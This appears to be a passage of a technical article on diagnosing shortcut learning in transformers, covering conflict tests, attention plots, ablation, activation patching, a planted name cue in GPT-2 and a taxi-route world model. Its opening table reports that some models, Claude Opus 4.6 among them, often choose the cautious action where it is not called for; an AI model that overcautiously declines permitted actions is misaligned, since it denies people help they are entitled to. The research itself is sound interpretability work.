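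| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models when only the first column was counted, but fourth when both columns were. A model that always chose the cautious action would score perfectly in the first column, just as a model that always copied the third token would pass the conflict case in the four-token task.

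The models were least accurate, at 73 per cent, on questions that required an object to be at the destination, such as the car-wash question. Their accuracy was at least 92 per cent for every other kind of requirement. Adding an irrelevant clause barely changed the results, but adding a clause of similar length that stated the requirement helped the models that had often missed it.

For seven models with public weights, Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that fully applied the requirement would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, following a curve much like the one for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B answered the original question correctly, but its curve had the same shape, with a weaker preference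 for walking to begin with.

These results show that the models rely on a cue, but they don't establish that the cue is a shortcut in the strict sense. That would require knowing how often the cue gave the right answer in the models' training data.

Grading can introduce its own errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers, including some to questions they had edited to remove the requirement. When the grading instructions still mentioned the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

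### What a behavioural test can miss

A conflict test can detect only the shortcuts that its designer thought of. HANS targets three rules about sentence structure, so a good score on it wouldn't rule out a shortcut based on particular words. Tests on new lengths or values can expose a shortcut that nobody anticipated, but only if it fails on those inputs.

We also can't identify the rule a model learned just by seeing it fail. When Yang and colleagues tested their models on written solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, accuracy fell to 24.5 per cent. They couldn't tell from this test what the models had learned, so they planted cues of their own. The models followed these cues when they were available, but that doesn't show that similar cues had caused the failures on longer solutions.

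Even when a model's errors match those a rule predicts, other rules can predict the same errors. In the four-token task, for example, "copy the second token" and "copy the token two places before the end" always copy the same token, so only sequences of other lengths can separate them. No behavioural test can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output on every possible input.

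## Diagnosing a shortcut inside the network

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so telling them apart means looking at their internals. To diagnose a shortcut, a researcher first reads the attention weights to form a hypothesis, then checks what the suspected head outputs. Next, the researcher removes or replaces part of the computation to see whether the answer changes, and finally predicts a new failure and tests for it.

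The first padding task is a good test case because we know how its model works. Suppose the input has 17 different letters, three fillers and a query, and the right answer is the last letter. An early head copies that letter to the first filler's position, and a later head reads it there. The padding numbers below are again calculated.

### Reading the attention weights

In a plot of the later head's attention, 99 per cent of the weight is on the first filler. This is a reason to suspect the padding, but at least three explanations fit. The filler may be an attention sink, which receives the weight while the head writes nothing. It may supply a constant, as padding does in the second task when it writes NONE. Or it may hold information about the letters.

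The plot can't distinguish between these because it labels each position with its input token, and the position may hold something else by the time the head reads it. Here, the useful content at the position labeled "padding" is a letter.

A reliance on padding can also be hard to see in a plot. In the earlier example with 96 unmasked fillers, each filler had a weight of only 0.008, about a twentieth of B's, but their weights totalled 0.79. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes this effect in general terms. Padding's share of attention depends on the sum of its exponentiated scores, so many weakly attended fillers can together take a large share unless the real tokens' scores are far higher. The researcher should therefore add up the weights of all the fillers.

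Several experiments have found that attention is a poor guide to importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. It goes back to 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Voita and colleagues found that removing heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens had some of the smallest effects.

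Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a similar mismatch in a two-layer transformer. The model sorted elliptic curves, a family of equations from number theory, into two classes using 128 numbers for each curve. In one head, position 11 had an attention weight of 0.101, but replacing its activation hardly changed the output. Position 31 had a weight below 0.01 but the largest effect of any position. Other heads may have attended to position 31, which is one reason a plot of a single head can mislead. The broad pattern of attention was still accurate, since the model relied mostly on prime-numbered positions.

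### Checking what the head writes

The next step is to measure how much each position adds to the head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine a token's attention weight with the length of its value vector and with how closely that vector points in the direction of the output. In the notation used earlier, where v_j is what position j would add with all the weight and o is the head's output, the contribution is

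c_j = a_j (v_j · o) / (o · o)

The contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention weight on a filler whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a letter whose vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the filler's. The filler then gets 80 per cent of the attention but accounts for only 14 per cent of the total contribution.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this measure on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters by setting the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero. They left attention sinks in place during the main tests. At every removal rate, removing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed predictions more than removing the most attended ones. But a large contribution doesn't prove that the answer depends on a token, because later layers may cancel the head's output or not use it.

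The researcher also needs to know which answer the head favours. In the padding example, multiplying the vector at the first filler by W_V, W_O and the output matrix shows that it raises the logit of the last letter by 8. Changing the last letter changes which logit rises, so the filler's contribution isn't constant. This check has to use the vector that the later head reads, because the padding embedding is identical in every sequence and contains no information about the letter.

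For heads that read token embeddings directly, a single number can summarise whether they copy. The matrices W_V and W_O, combined with the embedding and output matrices, give one matrix that links each token a head reads to the logits it changes. An eigenvector of that matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix returns unchanged except for a multiplying factor, its eigenvalue λ. If λ is positive, reading those tokens raises their own logits, and if it is negative, reading them lowers those logits. The copying score is

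Σλ / Σ|λ|

A head that raises the logit of whatever token it reads by 5 has a score of 1, and one that lowers it by 5 has a score of −1. A head that writes B when it reads A, C when it reads B, and A when it reads C has a score of 0.

Elhage and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread) proposed using eigenvalues to test for copying and found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying. They warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, if reading token A changes the logits of A and B by −1 and +2, and reading token B changes them by −4 and +5, the eigenvalues are 1 and 3. The copying score is then a perfect 1, even though reading A makes A less likely.

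A head may also be able to write something useful without attending to the right places. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* describes a small character-level model trained on Nietzsche's texts. One head's output was suited to completing brackets, but its queries and keys couldn't direct its attention well enough to complete them. Further controls contradicted the idea that the head had learned the grammar of quotation marks or parentheses, leaving the simpler explanation that it copied.

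### Removing and patching

Only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on the head. The simplest is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, so later layers receive activations closer to their usual ones.

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters in the second padding task, where the head writes nearly the same NONE vector every time. Mean ablation would replace each output with the average, which is almost the same vector, so the predictions would barely change and the head would look unimportant. Zero ablation would remove the vector and make NONE far less likely.

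A more precise test removes one token's contribution by setting its value vector to zero while leaving the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this value zeroing. Deleting the fillers from the input would give a result that is harder to interpret, because it would also change the sequence length and possibly the positions of other tokens.

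Activation patching, which Wu, Geiger and Millière applied to variable lookup, goes further by showing what information a position carries. In the padding example, the researcher could take two sequences that differ only in their last letter, B in one and E in the other. The researcher then runs the model on the sequence ending in B, but inserts the first filler's activation from the sequence ending in E. If the answer changes to E, that position carries the last letter. Konda uses a common measure of the effect:

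(patched − original) / (other − original)

Each term is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. The result is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if the model behaves as it would on the other input. In the padding example, patching the filler before the early head acts gives 0, because both inputs have the same padding embedding. Patching it after the head has acted gives 1, so the change shows where the letter moved.

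These tests separate three heads whose attention plots look alike.

| What the padding does | Set the padding's value to zero | Patch the padding from another sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (attention sink) | No change | No change |
| Writes NONE by default | NONE falls from 0.95 to 0.09 | No change |
| Carries the last letter | Right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.04 | Answer becomes the other sequence's last letter |

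The sink's row needs a qualification, because a token can affect the answer without writing anything. Suppose the only inputs are A C, A D, B C and B D, each followed by a query, and the right answers are T, F, F and T. The first head attends to B when it is present, and otherwise writes T for C and F for D. The second attends to A when it is present, and otherwise writes F for C and T for D. On B C, only the second head reads C, and it correctly writes F. Setting B's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. But masking B produces a tie, because B no longer draws the first head's attention away from C, and that head writes T.

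Patching can also separate position from content. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the other is the correct answer. One group of heads signals which name to avoid. The researchers built six sets of sentences that altered either the identity or the position of the names, then patched in those heads' outputs from each set. Altering the position signals had the larger effect. A researcher can test for a positional shortcut in the same way, by changing a token's position but not the token itself, or the reverse.

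A small effect from removing a head is harder to interpret than a large one. In the same GPT-2 circuit, the output of some backup heads depends on earlier heads, so removing an earlier head changes what the backup heads do. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads have the same function, removing either may have little effect, while removing both causes a failure. Comparing activations gives even weaker evidence. Himelstein and colleagues measured how much padding changed the internal states of language models, but such a change may not affect the answer.

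A large effect doesn't identify the rule either. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer*, Mooraj trained a two-layer model on sequences made of one eight-token pattern repeated four times. Accuracy was perfect, attention was diffuse, and removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy almost to chance. Mooraj concluded that the model used a positional shortcut. However, an induction head also needs position information, because it depends on another head that finds the previous token. Mooraj may also have missed an induction head by measuring attention eight places back from the query, where the current token last appeared. An induction head attends to the token after that, seven places back.

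Mooraj also rotated the sequences and added random prefixes, and neither change hurt performance. But both changes keep the repeats eight tokens apart, so a rule that copies from a fixed distance would also do well. Testing patterns of six or ten tokens would distinguish the two rules.

### Predicting a new failure

All the tests so far would give the same results on padded sequences for the model with the padding shortcut and for the repaired version, which is right at every length. They show that the model uses padding, but not that it has learned a shortcut. Showing that requires a conflict case, such as a full-length sequence, which only the repaired model should answer correctly.

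Someone who knows the mechanism can also predict how the model will behave on inputs that a behavioural test might never include. Suppose the task allows gaps, as in C A _ B _ _, where each underscore is a filler. The later head favours any filler that doesn't directly follow another filler, so it should split its attention between the third and fifth positions. The model should then give A and B a probability of 0.41 each, although only B is correct. If the model instead attended to the first filler in the sequence, it would give A a high probability.

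In a study of repeated letters, a researcher made this kind of prediction with trained models. Each 24-letter sequence was a random block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, repeated four times. An induction head should be able to predict everything after the first block. The researcher trained attention-only models with one or two layers, four heads per layer, and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters in total. One single-layer version had "smeared keys", which mix in the previous token's key and so allow one layer to act as an induction head.

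In every model, the current letter's embedding also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, without passing through a head. The copying score of that direct path was close to −1, so each letter lowered its own probability of coming next. This suggests a rule unrelated to induction, "never repeat a letter twice in a row". With 26 random letters, that rule excludes the right answer only about 4 per cent of the time.

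This suggested that the models would fail on blocks such as AABBCC, since only about one in 17,600 random blocks looks like that. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on these sequences and on another test described below.

| Test sequences | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Blocks of doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two different blocks, then the first one twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
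| Two different blocks, then the second one twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both models failed as predicted, with the loss rising by 86 per cent in the smeared-key model and 65 per cent in the two-layer model, but the rule may not explain the whole increase. In AABBCC, A is followed by both A and B. A head that matches only the current letter can at best give each successor a probability of one half, which would add about 0.5 to the average loss. The observed increases were 1.07 and 0.91, so this ambiguity could account for about half of each. Blocks such as ABCACB would be a useful control, because every letter again has two possible successors but none appears twice in a row.

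The last two rows of the table show how differently the two models worked. The smeared-key model mostly copied the letter five places back, which is always correct after the first block if blocks have six letters. The two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest suitable copy. The researcher therefore expected the smeared-key model to continue a sequence such as XYZRSTABCDEF by repeating ABCDEF, and the two-layer model to continue it by repeating XYZRST.

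The losses on the last 12 letters support this. The smeared-key model did somewhat better when the second block repeated, while the two-layer model did far better when the first block repeated. When the second block repeated, the two-layer model's loss was 6.42, which means it typically gave the next letter a probability of 0.16 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for guessing. The training data never contained two different blocks, so neither continuation contradicts it. The designer would have to decide which continuation is intended before calling either model's rule a shortcut.

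### When no single head holds the rule

A model sometimes combines many partial cues instead of following one rule that a researcher can locate. In a public interpretability challenge, participants examined a two-layer transformer trained to find the first character in a sequence that had appeared only once so far. After a b a c b, for example, the answer is c. The model had three attention heads per layer, no feedforward layers and about 99 per cent accuracy.

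A cleaner algorithm would identify every repeated character and then pick the earliest of the rest. The model did part of this. Some first-layer heads found duplicates, and second-layer heads lowered the duplicates' logits. Other first-layer heads attended to early characters that differed from the current one. Each property made a character somewhat more likely to be the answer, and the second layer added up this evidence.

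Three second-layer heads also split the work by letter, with one handling a and c, another d, e, f and j, and the third b, g, h and i. A more even split might have worked better, and the challenge's designers noted that there were many ways the network could have implemented a better algorithm.

Attention plots showed the duplicate-finding part but not the rest, because many positions each attended weakly to an early character. Researchers could see the rest only after calculating how each route through both layers changed the logits. Zero-ablating one second-layer head could also mislead, since it would probably cause errors mainly for the letters that head handles. A researcher who tested only sequences whose answer was a or c might conclude that one head did the whole task.

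### A planted shortcut in GPT-2

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied these methods to a shortcut in film reviews, using GPT-2. The model had to classify each review as positive or negative, and the researchers used actors' names as a cue to the label. A model can fit such data by predicting the label from the name when there is one and from the rest of the review otherwise.

The researchers found the relevant heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the network. The first of three runs records the activations on one version of a review, and the second records them on a version with a different name. The third run replaces the output of a chosen head while holding the other heads at their recorded values. Any change in the answer must then come from that head's direct effect, not its effect on other heads.

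This identified what the researchers call Label Heads, attention heads that push the output towards a label. They could respond to a name before the model had processed the whole review. To find which words caused these early decisions, the researchers developed Head-based Token Attribution. It uses the attention weights and value vectors to split a Label Head's output into one part per token, then scores how far each part favours one label over the other. A name with a large score is a candidate shortcut.

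A large score doesn't by itself make a word a shortcut, since "brilliant" might also push strongly towards a positive label. Someone still has to judge whether the cue is legitimate. It helps to look at a case where the cue conflicts with the correct label, such as a negative review that mentions an actor whose name usually appeared in positive ones.

Switching off the relevant heads made the model rely less on the names. The methods used on toy models therefore also work well enough on this model to find and weaken a shortcut.

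However, the researchers already knew which cue to look for. In an ordinary language model, a shortcut may depend on many words or on a combination of them, and there may be no second version of the input to patch from.

Switching off heads can also have side effects. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread series describes a head, previously studied for its role in tracking line widths, that also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". Removing this head to change one behaviour could disrupt the other two.

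### A faithful map behind failed tests

Looking inside a network can also show that a suspected shortcut isn't there. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The model trained on random routes chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its outputs looked little like Manhattan, and the model's performance fell sharply when they forced detours. They concluded that the model had not learned the real map.

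Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internals and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The model also used this information. When the researchers changed the stored location to a different intersection next to the destination, the model chose the correct turn from the new location in 93 per cent of 200 tests. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose the correct turn in only 8 per cent.

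The map was imperfect, but much better than the tangled one that the model's outputs suggested. In a test of whether the model had encoded where each street led, the correct next intersection had the strongest response for 77 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93 per cent.

Beckmann and colleagues traced most illegal turns to interference. The model represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 numbers, with most of the variation confined to 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, another intersection's signal can be stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. The behavioural tests made this more likely. In one test, 5.4 per cent of states were at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, compared with 0.1 per cent in the usual data.

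As a check, the researchers strengthened the correct location signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This supports interference as a cause, although more than a quarter of detours still failed. The model looks more like one that follows the right rule unreliably than one that has learned a shortcut.

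The result doesn't hold for every model trained on these routes. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same location test to a model trained on shortest routes, the model passed for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and editing the stored location rarely worked. It also failed every forced detour, so for this model the internal evidence agrees with the behavioural tests.
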